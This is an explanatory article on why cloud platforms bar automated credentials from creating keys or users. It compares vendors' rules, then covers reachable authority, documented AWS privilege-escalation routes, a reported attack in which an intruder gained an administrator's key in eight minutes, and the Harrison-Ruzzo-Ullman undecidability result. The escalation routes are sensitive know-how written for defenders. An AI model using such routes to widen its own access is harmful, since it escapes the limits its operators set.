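# Privileges that automated credentials can never hold: creating credentials and creating users

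## API keys, scopes and the power to issue more keys

An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with its requests so that an online service will accept them. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that a service takes from programs.) Companies use API keys for unattended work, such as nightly backups or publishing a new version of a website. The customer's administrator can usually choose what each key may do, but some services don't let administrators give any key the power to create more keys or user accounts. A few of these services apply the same limit to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions themselves.

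Suppose a six-person company sells a booking calendar to hairdressers and rents space for its website from a hosting service, which runs other firms' software on its own machines. One employee, the administrator, opened the hosting account and manages it. Whenever a developer finishes a change, a short program on the company's build server, called the deployment script, sends the new version to the host, waits a minute, and reads the logs to see whether the site came back up. Nobody has to type a password while the script runs, because it sends an API key that the administrator created a year ago and pasted into the build server's settings.

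### Principals, credentials and scopes

The host keeps a list of principals, the identities that it recognises and to which it attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on controlling access to stored information, calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The administrator's user account is a principal. The script could use a key that belongs to her account, but then the host's records would show her name beside a deployment at three in the morning, and the key could carry her permissions as well as those the script needs. According to Harness' *API keys*, the manual for a software delivery tool, a key has the permissions of the account used to create it. The usual remedy is a service account, a principal that represents a program. The company's service account appears in the host's records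 as "deploy-bot".

A credential is a secret or signed token that lets its holder act as a principal, such as the administrator's password or the script's API key. The API key differs from the password in that it is made for programs, usually lasts a long time, and works for anyone who has it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), part of a common standard for giving one application limited access to an account on another, defines a "bearer token" as one that any party in possession can use in the same way as any other, without further proof. An ordinary API key behaves the same way. The host can tell that a request arrived with deploy-bot's key, but it can't tell from the key alone whether the deployment script sent it.

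Scopes are the named permissions attached to a credential. The company's key has two, "deploy" and "read logs". If a bug made the script send a request to delete the customer database, the host would reject it. OAuth's standard error for this case is "insufficient_scope". Each service defines its own scopes, and Jones and Hardt note that there is no central registry. Atlassian's *Cloud admin scopes for API keys* lists nineteen scopes for keys that administer an organisation's account with that software firm, including "read:groups:admin" and "delete:policies:admin".

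A scope can give a key fewer privileges than its account has. Qlik's *API access control and trust boundaries*, a guide from a data-analytics firm, gives the example of a service account with the full administrator role whose credential can only read apps, because that is its only scope and the narrower of the two limits applies. But scopes help only where someone sets them. OpenAI's *Assign API key permissions* lists "All" as the default for a new key that belongs to a user. Atlassian has no scopes yet for some of its functions, so customers who need those functions must use a key without scopes.

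The standard advice is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

### Who is acting, what they may do, and who may change that

When a request arrives, the host first looks up the key to establish who is acting, in this case deploy-bot. This is authentication. The host then looks up the key's scopes to establish what deploy-bot may do with it, which is authorisation. In *Authentication, Access Control, and Intrusion Detection*, Sandhu and Samarati describe in general terms a component called the reference monitor, which checks every request against a database of authorisations before allowing access to the data. They insist on keeping authentication and authorisation apart,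 since even a perfect list of permissions is useless if the system has mistaken one party for another.

Administration governs who may add, alter or remove entries in that database. Sandhu and Samarati call it "one of the most important, and least understood, aspects of access controls". It is easy to overlook because it plays no visible part in an ordinary request. The host checks the key and the scopes and then deploys the site, without checking how the entries got there.

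Saltzer and Schroeder show why the omission matters by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. The file's list of authorised users shows only whether he has access now. One must also check whether O'Hara may change that list, whether he may change who may change it, and so on upwards. The same problem arises with the hairdressers' calendar. Suppose the administrator wants to be sure that the deployment script can never use the host's database functions to read customers' phone numbers. The script's key has no scope for the database, but this guarantees nothing about the future unless the script is also unable to alter the records that determine its access.

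So the useful way to sort scopes is by what they do to those records.

| Scope | What it does | Effect on the host's records of who may do what |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Shows what the site has been doing | None |
| Deploy | Replaces the site's code | None |
| Create keys | Adds a credential that the host will accept | One more secret lets its holder act as a principal |
| Create users | Adds a person's account | One more principal exists, which can receive permissions and credentials |

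"Read logs" and "deploy" are ordinary acts because they use the host's records of keys and users without changing them. Creating a key or a user is an administrative act because it changes how the host will identify who is acting in the future. This distinction doesn't depend on how much harm an act can do. A bad deployment can take the calendar down for every customer, while a new key that can only read logs may never hurt anyone. The deployment is still an ordinary act because, once the developers have restored the old version, it has left nobody with a new way in.

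Large platforms mostly place similar limits on who can create users and credentials. *Permissions required to access IAM resources*, in the manual for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, groups managing users and managing credentials together as administering identities. An AWS user needs explicit permission to create other users. At Harness, only an account administrator or someone with an equivalent role can create service accounts and their keys. OpenAI reserves service-account keys for organisation or project owners.

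AWS labels each action in its identity service by type. It labels attaching a permission policy to a user "Permissions management, Write", but labels creating an access key, Amazon's name for a kind of API key, only "Write". The labels seem to depend on whether an action involves a policy. An auditor who searched a program's rights for "Permissions management" would therefore miss its power to create keys.

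### Why a key is unlike a login

The administrator of the calendar company creates keys herself by logging in to the host's website, opening a page and clicking a button. If the script could use its key to create more keys, the host would receive nearly the same request, but the evidence behind it would be different.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out three levels of strictness for logins like hers. At the middle level, a person must prove two separate factors, such as a password and possession of a physical device, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. Her login opens a session, in which her browser receives a temporary secret, often as a cookie, and sends it with each click so that she need not log in again. NIST recommends that such a session end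 after 24 hours at the latest, and after one hour without activity. According to NIST's *Session Management*, making her prove her identity again is meant to confirm that she has not walked away from an open screen.

A session also has weaknesses. It does not require the second factor for every action, and a thief who copies the cookie may be able to act as the administrator until the session expires. But a person logged in recently to start the session, and the host will soon require her to log in again.

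The script's key has no second factor behind it, since a script cannot tap a button on a phone. Microsoft's rules for its cloud service, Azure, reflect this difference. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been extending compulsory multi-factor login to users who create, change or delete Azure resources through command-line tools and other programs, but it exempts "workload identities", its term for principals that stand for software. An employee must therefore pass a second check to delete a server this way, while a program using its own identity can delete the same server without one. The exemption is deliberate, and Microsoft advises customers to move their automation off user accounts and onto these identities. Microsoft also says that multi-factor login can block more than 99.2% of attacks that take over accounts. That is the company's own figure, and it concerns people's accounts, but it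 gives an idea of how much protection a second factor adds.

API keys can also stay valid for a long time. At Qlik, an OAuth token expires after six hours, but a customer can set an API key to last several years, and the end of a session doesn't affect it. Qlik's keys are easier to control in one respect, because the service checks a key's permissions at each request, while a logged-in user may keep old permissions until logging out. An administrator can therefore reduce a key's permissions without waiting for a session to end, but has to remember that the key exists.

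A key can also leak through copies of the file that stores it. The deployment script has to read its key from somewhere, and Microsoft warns that applications may keep such secrets in configuration files or directly in scripts. Developers share these files, build servers pack them into finished software, and sometimes they end up in public. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* reports that GitGuardian, a firm that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub, the code-sharing site, during 2025. GitGuardian also scanned stores of Docker images, which are packaged copies of software ready to run, that companies had left open to the internet by mistake. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 18% of the scanned images contained secrets,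 and 15% of those secrets still worked.

Like any firm in that trade, GitGuardian has an interest in reporting large numbers, and it concedes that many of the working secrets it finds could do little damage. Its figures on how long secrets keep working are harder to dismiss. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. GitGuardian says teams leave keys in place because replacing them risks an outage. This is plausible. The calendar company's key, for example, is a year old, no one is sure what else depends on it, and replacing it could break the next deployment.

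NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the person has left. With deploy-bot, no person was present to begin with, so nobody is watching how its key is used. Activity on the administrator's own account at three in the morning would look odd, and she could say the next day that she had been asleep. But the script's key is supposed to work at that hour, so a thief using it then would look much like the script in the host's records.

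### The missing scope

Forty hairdressing chains each ask the company for a separate copy of the calendar. Each copy needs its own key to write to its own storage at the host. The administrator doesn't want to create forty keys by hand and replace them all every few months. The deployment script already sets up each copy, so it could create the key at the same time. She opens the host's list of scopes to give the script "create keys".

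Why would a platform refuse an administrator who wants to give a key the scope "create keys"? The account belongs to her company, she can create as many keys as she likes by hand, and the host otherwise trusts her to decide what each key may do. The principle of least privilege does not rule this out, because her script now needs the power for its job. Some platforms do offer such a scope, such as DigitalOcean's *spaces_keys:create* for the keys to its file storage. Others withhold it. Atlassian's stated reason is that a key cannot use two-factor authentication. *API keys cannot create API keys via impersonation*, from the developer platform Braintrust, explains that Braintrust removed this ability from keys that once had it.

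## What it means for a privilege to be non-grantable

A privilege is non-grantable when the platform will not attach it to a given class of credential or principal, even if an administrator asks. The administrator of the calendar company has read the host's whole list of scopes and has not found "create keys". Perhaps she lacks the role that would show it to her, but if the host has decided that no customer may give this power to a key, the privilege is non-grantable.

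A privilege is non-grantable to a class of credentials if no credential in that class can use it under any setting the customer could choose. A key's scopes can't establish this, because they show only what the key can do today. "Creating keys is non-grantable" is incomplete without a class, such as "to API keys" or "to service accounts", because an administrator can usually still create keys by logging in.

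Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara's future access is easier to answer for a non-grantable privilege, because nobody at the customer's company can grant it directly. The vendor can still change its software, so the privilege stays non-grantable only as long as the vendor keeps the rule.

### Refusals that fall short of a ban

When a key can't do something, it's usually because nobody gave it permission. AWS's *GetFederationToken* operation provides an extreme example. It lets a program use a user's long-lived key to obtain temporary credentials that the program can pass to other applications. The program should send a policy listing what the new session may do. If it sends no policy, the session has no permissions, but the program can fix this by sending one with its next request.

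An administrator may also have switched a privilege off. GitLab, a service where companies store code and run builds, issues "project access tokens", which are API keys limited to one project. According to GitLab's *Project access tokens*, a customer can stop its users from creating these tokens for any project in a group. This restriction is the customer's own policy, which it can lift, but a developer who runs into it may mistake it for a rule of the platform.

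Some privileges need approval at each use. The host could let the deployment script ask for a new key, then hold the request until the administrator taps a button on her phone. The script would have the privilege, but with a condition attached. AWS has a similar rule. According to AWS's *get-session-token*, a user's temporary credentials can carry all of his own permissions, but they can't call any identity-management operation, such as creating a user or a key, without a second factor. However, the user supplies that factor only once, as a code in the request for the credentials, according to AWS's *Secure API access with MFA*. The credentials last 12 hours by default and up to 36, so one code typed in the morning can cover every key that a program creates until the evening, without anyone approving each key.

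The hardest case to distinguish from a ban is a privilege that only a special key can hold. Twilio, which sells an API for sending text messages and making phone calls, has such a key. Its *API keys overview* describes "Standard" keys, which can use everything except the parts of the API that manage accounts and keys, and "Main" keys, which can use those parts too. Creating keys is therefore non-grantable to Standard keys, but an administrator can still let a script create keys by making a Main key on Twilio's website and pasting it into the script's settings. Cloudflare also lets a token made for the purpose create other tokens. Twilio does have a narrower ban that covers all its keys. None of them can create a Main key, because Twilio offers that only on the website.

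Twilio's rules show that whether a privilege counts as non-grantable depends heavily on which class of credentials is meant. A vendor can make almost any restriction sound absolute by describing that class narrowly enough. The calendar company can test a restriction in practice by checking whether the same unattended script could do the job if the administrator gave it a different credential.

### Where a platform can enforce the ban

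A host can stop API keys from creating keys when it designs its API, when an administrator assigns permissions, or when a request arrives.

The simplest way to make a privilege non-grantable is to leave the operation out of the API. Anthropic's *Admin API*, the manual for the interface that the AI company's customers use to manage their accounts, says that programs can list, rename and deactivate API keys but can't create them. People create keys in the Console, Anthropic's website for customers. Administrators have no scope to grant for creating keys, because the API has no request that does it. For the same reason, a faulty permission check can't let a program create one through the API. The website must still have some way of creating keys, so the ban holds only if that route accepts nobody but logged-in people.

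A platform can instead keep the operation but refuse to grant the privilege for it to automated credentials. Microsoft has a list of permissions that administrators can't give to AI agents. Elasticsearch, a search engine made by Elastic, applies the restriction to keys created by other keys. Elastic's *Create an API key* warns that such a key can't have any privileges, and that the API returns an error if the request lists some. The new key can only authenticate. Refusing the grant keeps the platform's records accurate, because no key appears to hold a privilege that it can't use, but someone still has to find and remove grants that the platform accepted before it made the rule.

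The remaining option is for the platform to reject the request when it arrives, even if the key appears to have the permission. Braintrust returns error code 403 ("forbidden") with the message "API keys cannot create API keys". Braintrust's customers already had keys that could create others, so checking each call had the advantage of covering all those keys at once.

This approach can confuse people who rely on the permissions they see, because two tokens with the same listed permissions may behave differently. In GitLab's *Docs Update* (2022), an entry in its public issue tracker, a customer describes giving a group access token the Owner role and the broad scope "api" so that a script could use it to create short-lived tokens for reading stored software packages. GitLab refused the request with a message that the user did not have permission. The customer then sent the same request with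 a personal access token, which acts as a person and had the same permissions and scope, and GitLab created the new token. The customer thought it "reasonable to not allow bots to create bots" but had found no mention of the rule in the manual.

### Creating, listing, changing, rotating and revoking

Platforms often group several operations under "manage API keys": creating credentials, listing them, changing details such as their names or scopes, rotating them (replacing a credential with a new one and cancelling the old one), and revoking them (cancelling a credential without replacing it). Nearly all the bans cover creating credentials, but they differ on the other operations.

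Changing a credential can be as serious as creating one. If the deployment script's key could add scopes to itself, it would not need a second key to reach the customer database. Elastic prevents this by not letting an API key authenticate a request to update a key, and tells customers to make that request as the user who owns the key. Anthropic lets programs change keys, but only their names and whether they are active.

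Listing tokens reveals information about them but does not give access. According to GitLab's *Project access tokens API*, the list includes each token's scopes, role, expiry date and up to five IP addresses from which it was recently used, but not its secret. A thief could use the list to decide which token to steal next, but would still have to steal it. GitLab requires a personal access token to create project tokens and states no such requirement for listing or revoking them.

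Rotation complicates a ban on creating credentials because it produces a new one. GitLab allows a project token to rotate itself but not any other token. The new token has the same permissions and the old one stops working immediately, so the number of working tokens stays the same. The request can also set a new expiry date, so a token that is not allowed to create tokens can still extend its access past its original expiry date.

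GitLab has a separate scope, "self_rotate", that lets a token rotate itself. *Add a rotate_self scope for token*, a customer's proposal to GitLab for such a scope, explains the need for it. Without it, a token that only wrote to a code repository would need the broad "api" scope to rotate itself, or the customer would have to keep a second, broader token to rotate the first, and that one would need rotating too. A rule that didn't separate self-rotation from broader access would have pushed customers towards more powerful tokens.

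Azure DevOps, Microsoft's counterpart to GitLab, has no single API operation for rotating a token. Microsoft's *Manage personal access tokens (PATs) using REST API* tells customers to read the old token's details, use them to create a new token, and revoke the old one. Anything that can't create tokens there can't rotate them either. Microsoft bars service principals and managed identities, two kinds of principal that represent software, from revoking personal access tokens as well as from creating them.

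There is a good argument for letting every credential revoke itself. ModelsLab, which sells access to AI models, allows this for any token, however narrow its permissions, because a token that only a more powerful one can revoke is not safe to hand out. Revoking other tokens requires the scope "tokens:write". A ban on revoking other tokens makes some sense, because a script with that power could stop other scripts' work. But a script that revokes its own token stops only itself, so extending the ban to self-revocation removes a safety measure for no obvious gain.

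### Whether "never" means never

The table sets out what each platform refuses and which credential or session can do the same thing instead.

| Credential | What it can't do | Where the platform enforces this | What can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust API key | Create API keys | The call | A logged-in user |
| GitLab project access token | Create project, group or personal tokens; rotate other tokens | The call | A personal access token |
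| Elastic API key | Create a key with privileges; update a key | The grant for creating, the call for updating | A user |
| Microsoft personal access token for Azure DevOps | Create or revoke personal access tokens | The call | A token from a user's login |
| AWS session from GetFederationToken | Manage identities by API | The call | A console session |
| AWS session from GetSessionToken, without a second factor | Manage identities by API | The call | A session requested with a second factor |
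| Anthropic Admin API key | Create API keys; manage service accounts | No operation for creating keys; the call for service accounts | The Console for keys; an organisation-level OAuth token for service accounts |

Each platform has to give customers some way to create credentials or manage identities, but the platforms differ in whether an unattended script can also use it.

GitLab bars project tokens from creating tokens, but an administrator can still automate token creation by giving a script a personal access token that acts as her. Like a project token, it is a secret string that the script can read from a file. GitLab's manual links to an open feature request to let project tokens create tokens, so the ban looks at least partly like a missing feature. GitLab creates a "bot user" for each project token, so lifting the ban would also let project tokens create users.

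Elastic's reason is technical. When a user with privileges U creates a key and lists the privileges R it should have, the key gets only the privileges in both sets, U ∩ R. A child of that key, with its own list S, should then get U ∩ R ∩ S. This is logically possible, and Fly.io, a hosting service, lets a token's holder make a narrower version of it. But Elastic says its software calculates the overlap in a way that can't produce a child key with privileges. Elastic applies the same rule to programs that connect to its AI agents, and tells customers to create those programs' keys as a user. Outside its serverless product, this takes only a username and password, so a script with a stored password could create such keys even though a script with an API key can't.

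Microsoft gives the clearest security reason. Someone malicious could create tokens to open "multiple entry points" into a customer's Azure DevOps data, so Microsoft wants only "allowed users" to have this power. A caller must present a token that a user obtained by logging in through Entra, Microsoft's login service. Yet Microsoft built this part of the API to let users manage their tokens with automated processes. The login token works for up to an hour, but the software renews it without asking the user, who may not have to log in again for 90 days. During that time, a program can create tokens without the user being present. Tying the power to a person's identity still helps in finding out who was responsible.

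The AWS limits depend heavily on whether a request goes through the API or the AWS website, called the console. A session from GetFederationToken can't manage identities through the API, whatever its policy allows, and it can't obtain further temporary credentials. But its holder can exchange it, without a password, for a console session, where the limit on managing identities doesn't apply. If the session's policy permits creating users, the holder can create them in the console even though AWS refuses the same action through the API.

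A session from GetSessionToken can't enter the console this way. If the user requested the session without a second factor, it can't manage identities directly, whatever permissions it has. It can still take on a role, AWS's name for a set of permissions that different principals can use temporarily, and the role's credentials can manage identities if the role permits it. AWS advises administrators to require the second factor when someone takes on the role. If they don't, a user can manage identities through such a role without a second factor.

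Neither AWS limit applies to the user's long-lived key. If an administrator has given that user permission to create other users, the key can be used to do so without a second factor unless someone has added a condition requiring one. AWS expects the long-lived key to stay on a server where the customer can protect it, while the sessions from GetFederationToken go out to other applications. This may be why the strictest rule applies to the credential that expires soonest, which otherwise seems odd.

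Braintrust comes closer to a rule that automation can never create credentials. It suggests replacing the old arrangement with service tokens, which customers create in the website's settings, and warns that a request to create one with an API key may be refused in the same way. The ban also affects people. Companies used to create keys for individual users, but nobody can now do this centrally, so Braintrust advises asking each new user to log in and create a key.

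### Anthropic's mixed case

Anthropic does not allow any API keys to be created through the Admin API. An earlier version of the manual said that Anthropic allowed this only in the Console "for security reasons"; the current version keeps the rule without the explanation. Read narrowly, the rule stops a program from creating a key but not from arranging for a person to create one. A script with an Admin API key can invite a new member to the organisation as a developer, or promote an existing member to that role, and developers can manage API keys. The script chooses whom to invite, but a person still has to log in and create the key, and an invitation expires after 21 days.

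Anthropic treats service accounts differently, because a program can create them through the Admin API. To do so, the program needs an OAuth token with the scope "org:admin", which covers the whole organisation. An Admin API key is not enough. Anthropic gives that scope only to members with an administrator's or owner's role, so the requirement might seem to ensure that a person controls the creation of service accounts.

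An administrator can give a program a power close to that of creating credentials. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* describes "workload identity federation", in which a program proves its identity with a signed statement from an outside service, such as the one that runs its builds, and Anthropic exchanges the statement for a short-lived token. A federation rule determines which statements are accepted and which service account the token will act as. Once an administrator has used the Console to create a rule that gives one program the "org:admin" scope, that program can create service accounts and further rules on its own. It still can't create an API key, but each rule it creates lets any program that matches the rule obtain tokens for as long as the rule is in place, which for many purposes works as well as a key.

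Rules created through Anthropic's API can carry only two scopes, both limited to workspaces, which are divisions of a customer's account. Customers must use the Console to create a rule with any wider scope. They also cannot use the API to change the registered details of the outside service behind a wider-scoped rule. Otherwise, a caller could easily get around the first restriction by changing which signatures Anthropic accepts, and therefore which program receives the powerful token.

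Giving administrator access to a program is therefore, in Anthropic's words, "not something automation can bootstrap for itself". No credential that works through the API can be granted the privilege of creating an "org:admin" rule, not even the token from an administrator's own login, so administrators have to create the rule in the Console. This restriction comes closer than any other rule in the table to requiring a person to decide on each new grant of high authority, although Anthropic lets programs do nearly everything below that level.

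OpenAI's *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API* describes a similar system, in a trial version for its coding agent, where customers can use an Admin API key to create both the entries for outside identity services and the federation rules. Anthropic would refuse the equivalent request from a customer using an Admin API key.

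## How issuing a credential can raise authority

Anthropic's Console-only rule is meant to stop a program with modest access from creating a more powerful credential for itself. Whether a program can do this depends on what the platform lets a new credential hold. Suppose the calendar company has moved to a host that does offer a "create keys" scope, and the administrator is about to add it to the deployment script's key, which already has "deploy" and "read logs". The three scopes describe what the script can do with its own key, but not what it could do with the keys it creates.

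### Reachable authority

The reachable authority of a key k, written R(k), is everything that k may do directly, D(k), together with the reachable authority of every credential c that k can issue:

R(k) = D(k) ∪ R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ …

The sign ∪ combines sets, counting any shared member once. The definition refers to itself because a child key may also issue keys. To work out R(k), one lists the kinds of key that k can issue, then the kinds that those can issue, and so on until a generation adds no new kind. The list must end because the host has a finite number of scopes and principals.

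Suppose the host has forty scopes and the administrator's account has all of them. A second service account at the company, "backup-bot", has two scopes that deploy-bot lacks, "read database" and "read storage". The script's key has three scopes in every row of this table.

| What the host allows a new key to hold | Scopes the script can reach |
|---|---|
| Any scope | 40 |
| Any scope except "create keys" | 40 |
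| Everything that backup-bot may do | 5 |
| Everything that the administrator may do | 40 |
| Only scopes that the parent has | 3 |
| Nothing | 3 |

Counting scopes is a crude measure, because "read logs" counts as much as a scope that deletes the whole account. But it is enough to show that the administrator can no longer rely on her earlier guarantee that the script will never read customers' phone numbers, whether the reachable scopes number 40 or are just the five that include "read database".

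### When a new key can hold any scope

Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security services for websites, lets customers create a token that can create other tokens. Customers make this token on Cloudflare's website from a template called "Create additional tokens", and a program can then use it through the API. Cloudflare warns that the new tokens can have access to any of the user's resources. It strongly advises customers to give the original token no other permission, and recommends limiting how long it lasts and which IP addresses can use it.

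*One token, two accounts* (2026), an article by a small web firm, reports that Cloudflare rejects any request for a child token that could manage tokens itself, with the error message "sub-token is not allowed to have permissions to manage other tokens". A child therefore cannot create further tokens, but Cloudflare does not require its other permissions to be narrow. In the firm's example, the parent can only create tokens, while its child can deploy functions, manage storage and edit the records that direct visitors to a website, across two separate accounts. The firm chose not to give the child access to billing, users' personal settings or token management, though Cloudflare would have refused the last anyway.

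The article describes the rule as preventing a limited credential from issuing anything more privileged than a "sanitized copy of itself". The example contradicts this, since a copy of the parent without token management could do nothing, but the children can hold 39 scopes between them. The script already has the fortieth, which is why the second row of the table has 40.

Cloudflare advises giving the parent token no permission other than creating tokens. This keeps its list of permissions as short as possible but doesn't reduce the authority it can reach through the tokens it creates. An auditor who ranked a company's tokens by number of permissions would therefore put the most powerful one near the bottom. The advice is still sensible, because a token that does no other work can be kept out of most scripts and configuration files, where a thief might find it.

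The limit on addresses also gives some protection, since a thief elsewhere on the internet can't use the parent credential. But a thief who has broken into the build server is sending requests from a permitted address. The caller who creates a child credential sets its permitted addresses and expiry date. Unless Cloudflare checks those against the parent's limits, the thief could create a child that works from anywhere.

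Customers can limit breadth by choosing a different kind of token. Cloudflare has a separate permission for creating tokens that belong to an account, and according to *One token, two accounts*, a token of this kind can only reach the account it belongs to. A company that kept its test site and its live site in different accounts could give a script permission to create tokens for the test account alone. The script could still reach everything in the test account, but nothing in the live one.

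### When a new key can act as someone else

A host may also let the caller choose which principal the new key acts as. AWS's permission for creating access keys can apply to other users as well as to the caller. *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, a catalogue by the penetration-testing firm Rhino Security Labs, explains that anyone with this permission over another user can create a key for that user and gain that user's permissions. The caller gains control of the account if the other user is an administrator, but may gain nothing if the other user can do no more than the caller.

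This also makes the host's records misleading. If deploy-bot creates a key for the administrator and uses it to read the customer database, the records will show that the administrator read it. To trace the read to deploy-bot, an investigator would have to find the earlier entry in which deploy-bot created the key.

AWS blocks attempts to create a key for a user who already has two. But the usual advice, as Rhino Security Labs notes, is not to have two. An administrator who follows this advice leaves room for an attacker to add a key.

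The catalogue lists 21 routes to greater authority, including creating a key for another user and resetting that user's password. Several routes involve no new credential for a person. For example, AWS's Lambda service runs short programs, called functions, on request. Each function runs under a role, the kind of shared set of permissions described earlier. Anyone allowed to change a function's code can make it do anything its role permits, even if their own account permits none of it.

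So the definition of R(k) must also count a credential as issued if the holder can obtain it by making another program issue it or by taking over a program that already has it. Otherwise a key that cannot itself create keys would always look safe.

### An administrator's key in eight minutes

On 28 November 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Sysdig observed an attacker using both of these routes in one company's AWS account (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*).

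The attacker found working credentials in storage that the company had left open to the public. The credentials belonged to a user that the company had probably created to automate its AI tasks. This user could read settings across the account and change Lambda functions. Brucato and Clark do not mention that it had permission to create access keys.

The attacker first tried to take on roles with names like "sysadmin" and "netadmin", but AWS refused. The attacker then replaced the code of an existing function whose role had administrative permissions. The first of three versions targeted a user called "adminGH", who was not an administrator despite the name. The third created an access key for an administrator called "frick" and returned the key in the function's ordinary output. This happened eight minutes after the theft of the first credentials, including the time spent looking for administrators.

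By Brucato and Clark's count, the attacker then used 19 principals: 14 sessions under six roles, and five users. Four of the users already existed, and the attacker took them over by creating new keys for them. The fifth was a new user, "backdoor-admin", with full administrative permissions. To remove the attacker, the company would have had to find and close all 19.

Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting this kind of attack, infers that the attacker had help from a language model. Brucato and Clark base this inference on the speed and style of the code, and on references to accounts and a code repository that appear to be invented. They may well be right, but the route to control would have been the same if a person had written all the code.

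The stolen credentials had a modest D(k), but their R(k) covered the whole account. A rule against automated credentials creating keys would have stopped the function from issuing a key for "frick". But it might not have stopped the attacker, because an administrative role can usually also attach new permissions to an existing user, and the attacker already controlled one.

### When a new key can't exceed its parent

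If a child key can hold only scopes that its parent has, the script can never get more than its three scopes, however many keys it creates. Its children have at most those three, and so do all later keys descended from them.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines called a cluster, applies a rule of this kind to roles, which are lists of permissions that a "binding" attaches to users or service accounts. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a user can normally write a role only if he already has every permission in it, over at least as much of the cluster as the role will cover. Someone who can read stored secrets in only one section of the cluster therefore can't write a role for reading them everywhere. The same test applies when he attaches a role that somebody else wrote.

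Under this rule, a parent credential has to be at least as powerful as all its children together. The deployment script needs to create a storage key for each of the forty hairdressing chains, so its own key would need the scope "write storage", even though the script never writes to storage itself. Administrators who follow the principle of least privilege may dislike giving a program scopes that it only passes on.

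Kubernetes has two explicit exceptions that avoid the problem. A user with the "escalate" permission can write roles containing permissions the user lacks. A user with the "bind" permission can attach a role without having its permissions, and an administrator can limit this to particular roles. In the manual's example, a user may assign three standard roles, "admin", "edit" and "view", within the user's own section of the cluster.

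Such a user is almost as powerful as someone who has the admin role. The rule for bindings doesn't restrict who receives the role, so he could attach it to himself or to a service account he controls. His reachable authority therefore includes everything the admin role permits in that section. "Bind" restricted to three roles is still much safer than unrestricted "escalate", because an administrator can read the three roles and see the limits of the user's authority.

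Even without these exceptions, the subset rule covers only writing and attaching roles. Someone with the standard "edit" role can do neither, but can run programs as any service account in the same section of the cluster and read the secrets stored there. The Kubernetes documentation warns that this lets them gain the access of any of those accounts. The "view" role excludes stored secrets for the same reason, since anyone who can read another account's credential can use it without creating a new one.

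A platform can be stricter still and give new credentials no permissions. Elastic does this for keys created by other keys. Kubernetes starts most new service accounts with no permissions beyond reading public information about the API. Such an account adds nothing to its creator's reachable authority at first, but this may change depending on who can add permissions to it later. In Kubernetes, a creator who can also write bindings can add permissions to the account, but only ones that pass the subset test.

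### Whether anyone can calculate it in advance

The administrator would like to know the script's reachable authority before she grants the scope. She could work it out by hand for a host with one simple rule, but AWS and Kubernetes have many interacting rules. A program that could compute the answer from any platform's rules would be useful.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no such program can work for every set of rules. They represent a system as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, because one subject can have rights over another. The cell where a row and a column meet lists the subject's rights to the object. At the calendar company's host, the cell for deploy-bot and the website contains "deploy".

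Commands change the table. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If all of those rights are present, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. A new subject starts with an empty row. For example, a request to create a deployment key could be a command that checks whether the caller has "create keys", creates a new subject, and enters "deploy" in the new subject's row.

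A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that didn't contain it. The starting table is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. The administrator can always hand out "read database", so the answer would always be "unsafe" if she were left in.

Their main theorem is that safety is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the correct answer for every set of commands and every starting table. They prove this by building a system of rights that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape. An "own" right links each square to the next, and other rights record the symbol on a square and the state of the machine. Each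 move of the machine becomes a command that changes a few rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can determine for every machine whether that will happen.

The imitation depends on an endless supply of new subjects. Without commands that create anything, the table has a fixed size and only a finite number of possible contents, so a program could in principle check them all. That may not help much in practice. If the host has eight principals, three other objects and forty rights, the table has 8 × 11 × 40 = 3,520 places where a right may be present or absent, so there are 2 to the power of 3,520 possible tables, a number with more than a thousand digits. Harrison and colleagues prove that this restricted problem is complete in polynomial space, which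 puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. They think it probably takes exponential time.

Real hosts limit how many keys and accounts a customer can have, so the question is technically decidable for them. Harrison and colleagues point out that such a limit doesn't make the question easy to answer.

They found one case in which safety is decidable even though commands can create subjects: when every command performs a single operation. A command then can't create a subject and give it rights at the same time. New subjects all start out empty and alike, so a leak never needs more than one of them. If nothing is ever deleted, the shortest route to a leak has at most

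g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands before the leak itself, where g is the number of rights, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects. For the host above this gives 40 × 9 × 12 + 1 = 4,321.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in the proof of this case. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deletions make no difference, but by their definition a right also leaks if one command removes it from a cell and another puts it back. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, so this case is still decidable. They also considered whether a particular subject can gain a particular right to a particular object, which is closer to what the administrator wants to know, and proved that this too is undecidable in general.

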